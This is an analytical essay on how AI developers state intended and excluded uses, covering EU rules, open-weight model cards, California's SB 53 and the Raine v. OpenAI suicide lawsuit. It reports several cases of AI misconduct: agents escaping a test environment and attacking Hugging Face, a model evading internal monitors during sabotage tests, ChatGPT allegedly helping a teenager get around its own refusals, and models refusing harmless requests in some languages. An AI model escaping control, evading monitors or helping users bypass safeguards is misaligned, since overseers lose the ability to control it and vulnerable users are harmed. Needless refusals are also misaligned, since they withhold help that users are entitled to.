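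The Digital Omnibus is stricter about systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned providers from selling systems intended to produce such material. The ban also covers systems intended for other purposes if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The EU lists usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with training the system to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. But safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A ban in the terms of use that nobody enforces would probably not meet that test.

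The same approach would be harder to apply to hiring. Ranking applicants is lawful when the provider meets its duties, and a filter would have to distinguish an employer comparing applicants from an applicant comparing two drafts of her own CV. It could catch obvious cases, such as someone uploading 200 CVs with a job description and asking for the best ten. Under the draft guidelines, a developer that has excluded hiring in all its materials gains little by building that filter.

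## Excluded uses in the model cards of open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download a model, alter it and run it on their own computers. Most of these developers also publish a model card, usually without any legal duty to do so. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide documentation to companies that build on those models, but it exempts most models released under a free and open-source licence. California's reporting law covers only the largest developers. Open-weight cards are therefore a useful comparison for the compulsory ones that American hospitals received under HTI-1. If developers exclude uses just as readily when no law requires them to state a model's scope, a mandate isn't needed to explain the exclusions.

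### Warning labels and results by group

Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, presented the model card at a conference in January 2019. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, they based the list of out-of-scope uses on the warning labels on food and toys. They also wanted developers to test their models and report the results on the card by characteristics such as age, sex or skin type, and by combinations of these, since a model can work well for women in general and still fail women with dark skin.

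One of the sample cards by Mitchell and colleagues describes software that detects smiles in photographs. The card excludes using the software to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face appeared to be smiling. The results by group showed that the software too often classified older men as smiling, and Mitchell and colleagues suggested training it on more pictures of older men.

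The other sample card covers two versions of a program that scores how toxic a comment is. The original version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later one treated them more evenly. The developers improved the program instead of narrowing its stated scope, but they did so after users noticed the problem and before anyone wrote the card. The card recorded an existing fix, so the example does not show that cards lead developers to make fixes.

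Mitchell and colleagues also suggested testing a model on people other than its expected users, such as children or the elderly if the software is meant for a workplace. They conceded that a card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and recommended outside audits.

### OpenAI's exclusion of every deployed use

OpenAI's CLIP (January 2021) sorts images into whatever categories the user types in. A shop could enter "shoe", "bag" and "hat" and have CLIP sort its photographs without further training. Yet OpenAI's *Model Card* for CLIP excludes "any deployed use case of the model - whether commercial or not".

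OpenAI said that CLIP's accuracy varies greatly with the list of categories, so a good result on one list is little evidence of how it will do on another. It advised against using CLIP even for image search in a restricted setting unless someone had thoroughly tested it on a fixed list. It excluded surveillance and facial recognition regardless of how well the model performed, and limited use to English because it had not tested other languages.

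These limits came partly from testing. OpenAI had CLIP sort pictures of people into categories that included crimes and animals, and found significant disparities by race and gender. The disparities changed when OpenAI changed the categories. A developer reading this would learn that CLIP can fail in this way and how to test for it.

People built on CLIP despite OpenAI's exclusion of deployed use. The first version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, used CLIP's text component to interpret prompts. NVIDIA offers CLIP in its online catalogue, with a notice that anyone testing it assumes the risk of harm. The card for PLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to pathology images, repeats the exclusion. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, counted 6.4 million downloads of one version of CLIP in one month in mid-2026. Many of those downloads were probably made by automated systems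 fetching the same file again, or by researchers, who were among OpenAI's intended users.

The ban on deploying CLIP exists only on paper, since nothing in the downloaded files prevents deployment. But OpenAI released CLIP for free, so it had less to gain from the ban than the transcription company in the earlier example.

### More languages for Llama

Meta may have widened the stated scope of its Llama models by testing them. It offered Llama 3 for use in English and put other languages out of scope, though it let developers adapt the model to them. According to a footnote in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta had trained these models on multilingual data, so they could already answer in languages it excluded.

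| Version | Languages supported for text | What Meta published about other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, April 2024 | English | A warning to expect weaker performance |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Adds French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai | Safety error rates for English and non-English |
| Llama 4, April 2025 | Adds Arabic, Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese | Average scores on multilingual tests |

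Before extending its list of supported languages in July 2024, Meta found that safety training in English did not readily carry over to other languages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* compares English with other languages on how often the models broke Meta's safety policy and how often they refused harmless requests. In NVIDIA's copy of the Llama 3.1 card, Meta described the supported languages as those that "meet performance thresholds for safety and helpfulness", and strongly discouraged using other languages without further work.

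An independent test gives some support to Meta's claim. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) put the same prompts to models in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish and judged whether each answer was safe. The verdict was the same in all five languages for 89.4% of prompts with the small version of Llama 3 and 93.8% with the small version of Llama 3.1.

However, agreement between English and each other language fell slightly, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. English may have differed from the other four languages more often. In the propaganda category, for example, Llama 3.1's safety score was 55% in English and 96.5% in German. A prompt on which only English differs lowers agreement for all four pairs but counts as one disagreement across the five languages. Answers that agree across languages can also all be unsafe, although Llama 3.1's overall safety score was 98.7%.

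Llama 3.1 is still a fairly good example of earned coverage, because Meta identified a problem with other languages and measured it before supporting them. The evidence for Llama 4 is weaker. Meta's card, which appears on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page, gives only averages across languages, which can hide a poor result in one language. The larger Llama 4 model scored 92.3 on MGSM, a set of maths problems, compared with 91.6 for the largest Llama 3.1. Neither MGSM nor TyDi QA, the card's other multilingual test, includes Tagalog or Vietnamese, so Meta added both languages without giving a score for either. Meta did have multilingual specialists try to provoke harmful answers, and it may have unpublished results.

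Llama 4 was trained on 200 languages, but Meta supports only 12 and makes developers responsible for safety in the rest. For questions about images, Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists English as the only supported language.

Other developers can sometimes do this work. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that a Llama model refused 25.0% of harmless requests in Amharic and 20.8% in Bengali, but only 6.4% in English. After safety training in many languages, it refused none in Amharic, 1.1% in Bengali and 5.8% in English. Meta supports neither Amharic nor Bengali. People who speak an excluded language may therefore get a model that is both less safe and needlessly unhelpful.

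### Meta's limit on European developers

Llama 4 and some earlier Llama models can process images as well as text. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the right to use such models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there, but not from people who only use a product built on one. A French company therefore may not build a product with the model. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that an American company may build one, even using programmers in its EU office, and sell it to customers in France.

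Meta probably imposed the restriction to limit its exposure to EU law. The model's performance can hardly be the reason, since it analyses a photograph in Lyon just as it does in Chicago. The restriction also doesn't protect Europeans from the model's errors, because they can use it through foreign companies' products. If Meta's concern was legal exposure, this is one of the clearer cases of regulation leading a developer to narrow its stated scope, but Meta could have been responding to any of several EU laws, not just a disclosure rule.

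### Google's medical model and who must test it

Google released MedGemma, a set of models for developers of medical software, in May 2025. The *MedGemma 1 model card* says that outputs should not "directly inform clinical diagnosis", treatment or other patient care. Developers must first adapt the model to their use and validate it on suitable patients and equipment. The card also discloses that Google tested MedGemma mainly on single images, did not test it in longer conversations, and ran its safety tests mostly in English.

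Google's own figures show why local testing matters. The smaller model scored 88.9 out of 100 for identifying five conditions in one collection of chest X-rays, but 48.1 in another. Google had used the first collection in training, and differences in how people labelled the images might also explain part of the gap. InfoQ (2025) reports that Vikas Gaur, a clinician, gave the smaller model an X-ray from a patient with confirmed tuberculosis, and it described the image as normal. This is a serious error, but a single case is little evidence of how often the model fails.

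According to The Decoder, Google's licence for MedGemma permits research and development but not direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval. Google therefore leaves the testing to whoever turns MedGemma into a medical product, and regulators can require that company to do it. This makes Google's disclaimer easier to defend than OpenAI's for ChatGPT Health, which goes directly to patients without another company testing it first. But a clinic could bypass this testing by downloading MedGemma and using it without seeking approval.

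*Next generation medical image interpretation with MedGemma 1.5* (Golden and Mahvar, 2026) announced better support for medical images, including analysis of CT and MRI scans, but still described the models as starting points for developers. Google has widened the range of technical tasks it supports while keeping clinical use out of scope. The Decoder reports that Taiwan's National Health Insurance Administration has used MedGemma to analyse more than 30,000 pathology reports on lung cancer surgery, and that a Malaysian company uses it to answer questions about treatment guidelines. Neither use necessarily amounts to diagnosing a patient, though the second could influence treatment.

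### Surveys of model cards

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the 32,111 model cards that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers usually described how they had trained a model (74.3% of cards) but seldom described its limitations (17.4%) or test results (15.4%).

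Disclaimers, which no law required, were far more common on the cards of popular models. Among the 100 most downloaded, 39% had a limitations section, and 89.2% of those sections included a disclaimer such as "not intended for production". Across all cards, only 11.6% of limitations sections had one. By these figures, about 35% of the top 100 cards carried such a disclaimer, compared with 2% of all cards. Popular models may come from companies with more lawyers, or their developers may see more need to warn a larger audience.

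A more recent survey, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. The researchers searched the cards for safety terms drawn from a US government list of AI risks, and recorded licences and acceptable-use policies. They found a card for 99.6% of the models, safety-specific fields for 75.2% and an acceptable-use policy for 21.2%.

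The 75.2% figure probably overstates how many cards discuss safety. The search terms include "capabilities", "availability" and words beginning with "environment", any of which could appear in an advertisement. A card advertising a model's coding capabilities would count as mentioning chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because "capabilit*" is one of the terms for that category.

Chae and colleagues also found that safety sections often contain only general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model may generate harmful content, and don't explain what the developer tested or what made the model fail. The researchers don't report how many sections were like this, so the finding is a judgement from reading the cards. The amount of safety documentation depended mostly on the developer and had almost no relation to downloads. This doesn't contradict the earlier survey, which compared the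 most popular models with tens of thousands of obscure ones.

It is hard to tell whether exclusions have become more common. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found out-of-scope uses on roughly 60% of 100 cards, while Liang and colleagues found warnings about misuse in only 8.1% of the sections on use. But the sample of 100 cards was unusually well documented, since over 90% also described computing requirements and evaluation metrics.

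Model cards include disclaimers more often than results by group, which Mitchell and colleagues considered central. Liang and colleagues found that developers tended to report a single figure for a whole test set. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with published ethics guidelines. All ten described the quality of the model's data and results, but developers rarely explained which factors affected accuracy and often neglected fairness. Without a mandate, many developers have kept the disclaimers from the original proposal but not the results by group, which take more work.

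### Why developers can't easily enforce exclusions

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can block users or filter requests, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot do either once people have downloaded it. Meta says it cannot see what users type into a downloaded Llama model or what the model answers. It gives the example of an electricity company that wants to use Llama to manage the grid in Burlington, which Meta's policy forbids. If the company did so on its own computers, Meta would probably find out only if someone reported it. Training the model to refuse such requests may not help either, because anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

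The developer may also have no contract to enforce. Chae and colleagues explain that a use policy binds people only if they agree to it or have adequate notice, and US courts have been sceptical of terms that appear only behind a link. Users may never see an exclusion written only on the model card.

Permissive open-source licences can also undermine the exclusions in a model card. They cover 61.4% of the 500 models, and the most common one, Apache 2.0, grants broad rights to use, change and redistribute the model. If a developer releases a model under Apache 2.0 and writes "not for medical use" on its card, a medical company can argue that the licence gave it permission. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source doesn't allow a licence to exclude particular fields of work.

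Alibaba's Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the 500, mostly use Apache 2.0. Alibaba also has a usage policy that restricts high-risk uses, but the models' cards and licences don't mention it. Chae and colleagues therefore left Qwen out of their count of acceptable-use policies. Including Qwen would have raised the share from 21.2% to 40.4%, but many Qwen users would never have seen the policy.

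Meta and DeepSeek instead write use restrictions into their own licences. This gives them a stronger claim, but that claim may still fail because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, a user may not need the developer's permission.

The AI Act may unintentionally discourage licences that forbid particular uses. Its documentation exemption is for free and open-source licences, and a licence with such restrictions may not qualify. A developer that wants the exemption therefore has a reason to choose Apache 2.0 and list its excluded uses only on the model card, where they are much harder to enforce.

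Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 with a use policy attached. They would also have users acknowledge safety information before downloading a model, and let hosting sites remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These measures would give users clearer notice, but they couldn't retrieve copies people already have. Developers would use the proposed card to describe how the model responds to particular kinds of misuse, but they could tick a box for risks they haven't evaluated. Ticking the box, like writing "not available" on the hospital cards, is honest and takes much less work than testing.

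### Limits that help the next developer

Meta argues in the Llama 4 card that no developer can test for everyone, and this argument is especially strong when anyone can download the model. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) write in *Blueprints of Trust* that clear documentation helps an organisation judge where misuse could create liability and which safeguards it needs.

Disclosing a limit helps developers only if the limit is specific. Meta discloses that it tested Llama 4 on up to five images at a time, so a developer who needs ten knows what to test. A warning that a model "may generate harmful content" applies to every language model, so it doesn't help a developer decide what to do.

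Developers seem unlikely to lose many users by publishing a model card. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of 92 similar models. Downloads of the models with new cards rose moderately over the next three weeks. The cards described more than the models' limits, so the experiment can't show whether users heeded the exclusions.

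Some tests are also better left to the next developer. Google can't test MedGemma on every hospital's scanners and patients, but a company building a product for particular hospitals can test it at those hospitals. Leaving out a language test is harder to justify. If 200 companies want to use Llama in Vietnamese, one thorough test by Meta could replace much of the testing they would each have to do, and Meta could fix any problems it found in the model they share.

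## Intended uses in frontier model transparency reports

Developers of open-weight models have been listing excluded uses on their model cards without a legal requirement to do so. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required developers of the largest models to publish a "transparency report" with each new frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it, and the largest companies must also summarise what they know about catastrophic risks.

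SB 53 replaced a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to carry out their recommendations. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and said the bill relied on transparency to make developers accountable.

### Who reports, and on what

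AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers also |
|---|---|---|
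| When deploying a new or substantially modified model | Publish the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, general restrictions and a way to get in touch | Summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their safety framework |
| At all times | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year |
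| In confidence, to the state | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Summarise the risks of using their models internally, normally every three months |
| Fines for breaking these rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A developer can put all the public items in its usual system card, the long safety document that companies publish with a new model.

For intended uses and languages, SB 53 requires only disclosure. Developers must list the languages a model supports, but they don't have to say which ones they tested or provide evidence that the model works for the listed uses. A developer could apparently comply by describing the intended uses as broadly as "writing, coding and analysis".

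The part about catastrophic risk is more demanding, but it covers only the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evading control. A wrong reading score or bad advice about chest pain is far below that threshold, so the few lines about intended uses and languages are the only required part of the report that is relevant to ordinary mistakes.

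New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that brought it closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act now uses California's $500 million revenue threshold. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York, unlike California, is setting up an office with the power to write detailed rules. That office could decide matters that California leaves to developers. Illinois has also passed a frontier law, and American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026)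 compares all three.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the tasks a model is meant to perform and its acceptable-use policy. They give this documentation to regulators on request, and a version of it to companies that build on the model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) contrasts this with California, where the disclosures go on the developer's website. The EU does make developers publish a summary of their training data, but readers may learn little from it about who can rely on the model. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, criticised OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 for not giving an exact list of languages. Even an exact list would not show how well the model answers in each language.

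### OpenAI and Anthropic before and after the law

SB 53 doesn't seem to have changed much in what OpenAI and Anthropic publish about the uses of their models.

| | Before the law | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 card, August 2025: safety tests on conversations like those of real users, in multiple languages | GPT-6 Astra card, September 2026: harder safety tests drawn from real use, with separate tests for users under 18 and for browsing and office work |
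| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 card, November 2025: tests of safeguards, honesty, work as an agent and catastrophic risk | Summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, September and October 2026: similar tests, a line or two on what each model does best, and a link to the Usage Policy |

Anthropic (2026) describes Sonnet 5.5 as strongest at everyday tasks, fixing bugs and producing documents, slides and spreadsheets, and says it built Haiku 5.5 for high-volume work such as summarising. These descriptions help customers choose between models, but they don't exclude any uses. Under "Acceptable Uses", all three summaries only refer the reader to the same policy. None of the summary tables has an entry for languages, although SB 53 would allow Anthropic to list them in the full system card instead.

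Anthropic and OpenAI were already publishing long safety assessments, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card, before SB 53 took effect. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that the major developers had voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but complained that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The law may therefore have had more effect on companies that had published less.

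This comparison can't establish what the law caused. It covers only two developers, both of which sell mainly general-purpose models, and it has no comparison group that wasn't subject to the law. The models also changed a great deal in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra can do more on a computer without supervision than GPT-5 could, so OpenAI would have had reason to add tests of that ability even without California's law.

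OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains one good example of a developer testing for a group it could have tried to exclude. According to the card, OpenAI trained the model to apply stricter limits when it knows or predicts that a user is under 18. It then tested the model in six areas, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, although SB 53 doesn't require this testing. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol in all six. The tests use deliberately difficult cases, so they don't show how often teenagers get a harmful answer. They also measure safety more than usefulness, so a chatbot could pass them and still be bad at helping a 14-year-old with algebra.

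### Why excluding a use saves little

The EU's rules for high-risk systems give the developer of a general chatbot a reason to exclude hiring from its intended uses, because doing so can free it from expensive duties. SB 53 doesn't create a similar incentive, because listing or excluding a use such as medical advice doesn't change what the developer has to test. Excluding a use might still help the developer in a lawsuit, but that incentive existed before SB 53.

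A large developer also has to assess catastrophic risks from uses it forbids. The law covers any "foreseeable and material risk" from developing, storing, using or deploying the model, and the terms of service are unlikely to deter people who want to build a biological weapon.

In practice, developers partly enforce this exclusion. Anthropic considers Sonnet 5.5 able to give significant help to someone with basic technical training who wants to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and it runs automated filters to detect and block such requests. For the more capable Opus 5.5, it uses broader filters that also limit some biology research that could do good as well as harm. These filters restrict legitimate researchers in a way that a policy statement alone would not. But the law probably didn't prompt this approach, since Anthropic had already released Opus 4.5 under its stricter "AI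 Safety Level 3" protections in November 2025.

### Whether a model counts

A developer can save more by keeping a model outside the reporting duty altogether. Whether the duty applies depends on four terms, some of which give the developer a lot of discretion.

| Term | What SB 53 says | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later training of the same model | Outsiders usually can't check the total |
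| New | No definition | Whether a product built on an existing model ever counts |
| Substantially modified | The developer's framework must describe how it decides | How large a change has to be |
| Deployed | Made available to a third party, except mainly for development or evaluation | How to treat limited trials with customers |

The argument over what counts as "frontier" predates any law. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although it said the model outperformed some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a spokesperson's explanation that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model". OpenAI later offered the model to paying ChatGPT users as well. The company may have been right that GPT-4.1 posed no new dangers, but it decided for itself what "frontier" meant, and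 outsiders had no system card to check that judgment against.

SB 53 replaces that judgement with a numerical threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on a model's original training and 3 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers). The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model is a frontier model however the company describes it. If the developer then uses 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a smaller model from scratch on the larger one's answers, the smaller model may fall outside the law even if it is nearly as capable, because the definition doesn't expressly count the computing that went into the larger model. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by January 2027, and must consider whether outsiders could verify them.

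The label also affects how much testing a developer does under its own policies. Anthropic published a card for its small model, Haiku 5.5, but used only automated tests of its knowledge of chemical and biological weapons because the model "is not at the frontier". It didn't run the more expensive tests with human experts and participants. That is reasonable if a more capable model has already had those tests, and Haiku 5.5 did score below Claude Opus 5 on the automated ones. But it scored about the same as or higher than Sonnet 5, so a model can be more capable than the word "small" suggests.

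Four days after first correcting its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed a commitment about "all future models" more capable than Opus 4.5 so that it covered "all future frontier models". Anthropic said it was restoring the original wording, so this was a correction rather than a retreat. But anyone relying on the commitment now needs to know what Anthropic considers a frontier model.

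The law mostly leaves developers to decide what counts as "substantially modified". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's rules, sets no explicit test. It says OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. OpenAI will also consider every six months whether to update its reports on the most capable models covered by the EU rules, but it won't if a more capable model is due within a month.

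So far, OpenAI doesn't seem to have used this freedom to publish as little as possible. In September 2026 it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card as an appendix. A week later it added "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, though it could have argued for leaving them out because they are a new product and not a new model. An appendix is easier to overlook than a separate card, but it is much better than what users of GPT-4.1 got.

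The word "deployed" leaves the largest gap. In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face for about two and a half days. OpenAI hadn't released those models, so it didn't have to publish a transparency report on them. It did have to send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents, but state officials said this attack fell below the threshold for an incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). All but one of the law's definitions of an incident require death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

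### Disputes over OpenAI's own rules

The main disputes of 2026 have been about whether OpenAI kept its promises, not which uses it excluded. SB 53 lets large developers write their own safety frameworks but requires them to follow what they write. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times.

In February, the group said that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards were necessary only when that capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods, which it believed the model lacked. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also called its own wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. If the framework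 originally required the safeguards for every model with high cyber capability, the autonomy condition works much like an exclusion, because it narrows OpenAI's promise without changing the product. The two sides dispute whether the framework originally meant that.

The September complaint concerned missing risk ratings. OpenAI's framework names four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It sets three severity tiers for each of them except manipulation. But Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI didn't assign tiers to any of its major models released since May, including Astra. OpenAI told them it was confident it had complied. It had rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category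 for loss of control.

For cyber risk, the missing tier makes little practical difference. The Astra card says the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without human guidance, which closely matches the description of Tier 3. The tier for loss of control is harder to infer without OpenAI's conclusion, though the card gives much of the evidence. It reports that Astra can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage, while Tier 2 describes a model that can "reliably" evade detection.

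OpenAI's best defence is the wording of its framework, in which it promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and calls most of the tiers for loss of control exploratory. But OpenAI also says there that it reviews the tiers for each kind of risk when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, which weakens the defence. If it did that for Astra, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results, and if it didn't, it may not have followed its framework. No court has ruled on either complaint.

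### The safety of a modest promise

These disputes give a developer's lawyers a reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework commits it to testing every new model in 12 languages, and another's says it will test "in multiple languages where appropriate". If each tests in 11, only the first has broken its framework and risks a fine.

SB 53 partly protects honest mistakes. A statement about catastrophic risk isn't unlawful if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that tests carefully and reaches the wrong answer should be safe. But this exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to follow the framework. A company that openly admits to missing its own target could still be fined, and the simplest way to avoid that is to set a target it can't miss.

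OpenAI's framework is what one would expect under such a rule. It makes precise commitments where the law is precise, such as publishing material changes within 30 days and reviewing the framework at least once a year. Its commitments are weaker where the law leaves the content to the company. For example, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", though the law only requires it to describe how it approaches outside assessment. This doesn't prove that penalties made OpenAI cautious, because some of the vagueness reflects real uncertainty. Nobody has a settled way of measuring loss of control, so a precise promise about it might commit the company to a useless test.

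The fine can't be the main reason for caution. A large developer has revenue of more than $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of it. A broader lawsuit could cost far more. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September, and the state sued in November. On its first page, the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws but not SB 53. It alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. If the state wins, companies will see more financial risk in making reassuring statements on their websites.

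False claims about ordinary uses carry less legal risk under SB 53, because its ban on misleading statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework but not languages or intended uses. A developer that wrongly said its model supported Bengali would face more risk under general consumer law.

The reports still include some bad news, despite companies' fear of liability. OpenAI disclosed near the top of the Astra card that its monitoring reveals less of Astra's thinking than it did of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic said in August that it had raised its estimate of the risk from misbehaving models from very low to low. Companies that cared only about avoiding lawsuits would probably have disclosed less.

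### What outsiders can check

In 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* described the bill as a "trust, but verify" approach, and defenders of the law still make that case. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, argues that AI changes too quickly for legislators to know which safeguards to require. The law therefore lets companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. On this view, the reports are worth having even if they change no product immediately, because they supply the evidence for better laws later.

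The Midas Project's complaints support this argument. A small nonprofit could compare OpenAI's framework with its system cards only because both were public, and the law made a broken promise a possible offence rather than just an embarrassment. Outside scrutiny seems to have achieved less without a law behind it. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which predates SB 53, quoted a statement that OpenAI's models learned from "diverse datasets" and gave the company no credit for disclosing how it acquired training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gave Anthropic a point for a fuller answer that described its web crawler. The Astra card still uses the phrase "diverse datasets", and SB 53 doesn't require a fuller answer.

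But outsiders can mostly check one document against another. They can see that a tier is missing, but not which tier would be right or what happens inside the company. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI has told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but has refused to give details of all the incidents. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security details from published documents if they describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

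Employees are better placed to know when a report is wrong. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for telling the Attorney General about a substantial danger of catastrophe or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The Carnegie report recommends that California go further by strengthening independent evaluation and making sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents. These measures would help to verify claims about catastrophic risk, but they wouldn't help a school in Los Angeles find out whether a model marks essays fairly, because the developer never had to make a checkable claim about that.

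## Terms of use as a defence in lawsuits over harm to users

SB 53 leaves ordinary harm to users mostly to the courts, where a developer's stated scope can serve as a defence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over the death of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, OpenAI argues that he used the chatbot in ways its terms of use forbade. If courts accept this argument, a developer can limit its liability for a dangerous use by forbidding it in its terms. If they reject it, the earlier example of the transcription company, in which a disclaimer shifted 80% of the liability, greatly overstates how much disclaimers protect developers.

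### The Raine family's claims and OpenAI's answer

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him dangerous information and discouraged him from telling them how he felt. Their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition.

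The family says that Altman brought forward the release of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they want OpenAI to verify users' ages, require parental consent for minors, provide parental controls, and automatically end conversations about methods of self-harm. OpenAI's terms already required users under 18 to get a parent's permission, so the family is partly asking the company to enforce its own rule.

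OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Booth (2025), in *ChatGPT firm blames boy's suicide on 'misuse' of its technology*, reports that the company denied that ChatGPT caused the death and said that any harm was due at least partly to Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI relied on several of its terms, which the product enforced to different degrees.

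| Term | What enforced it when Adam used ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Users under 18 need a parent's permission | Nothing, since OpenAI did not ask the parent |
| No use for suicide or self-harm | Training to refuse and to suggest sources of help, though the conversation could continue |
| No bypassing of safety measures | The same training, which users could sometimes get around |
| No reliance on output as the only source of truth | Nothing, since this term only tells users what to do |

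OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It also said he had described suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used the chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI also claimed he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the warnings.

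The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act. The family says ChatGPT itself suggested a pretext to get past its refusals. They also say OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing ended the conversations.

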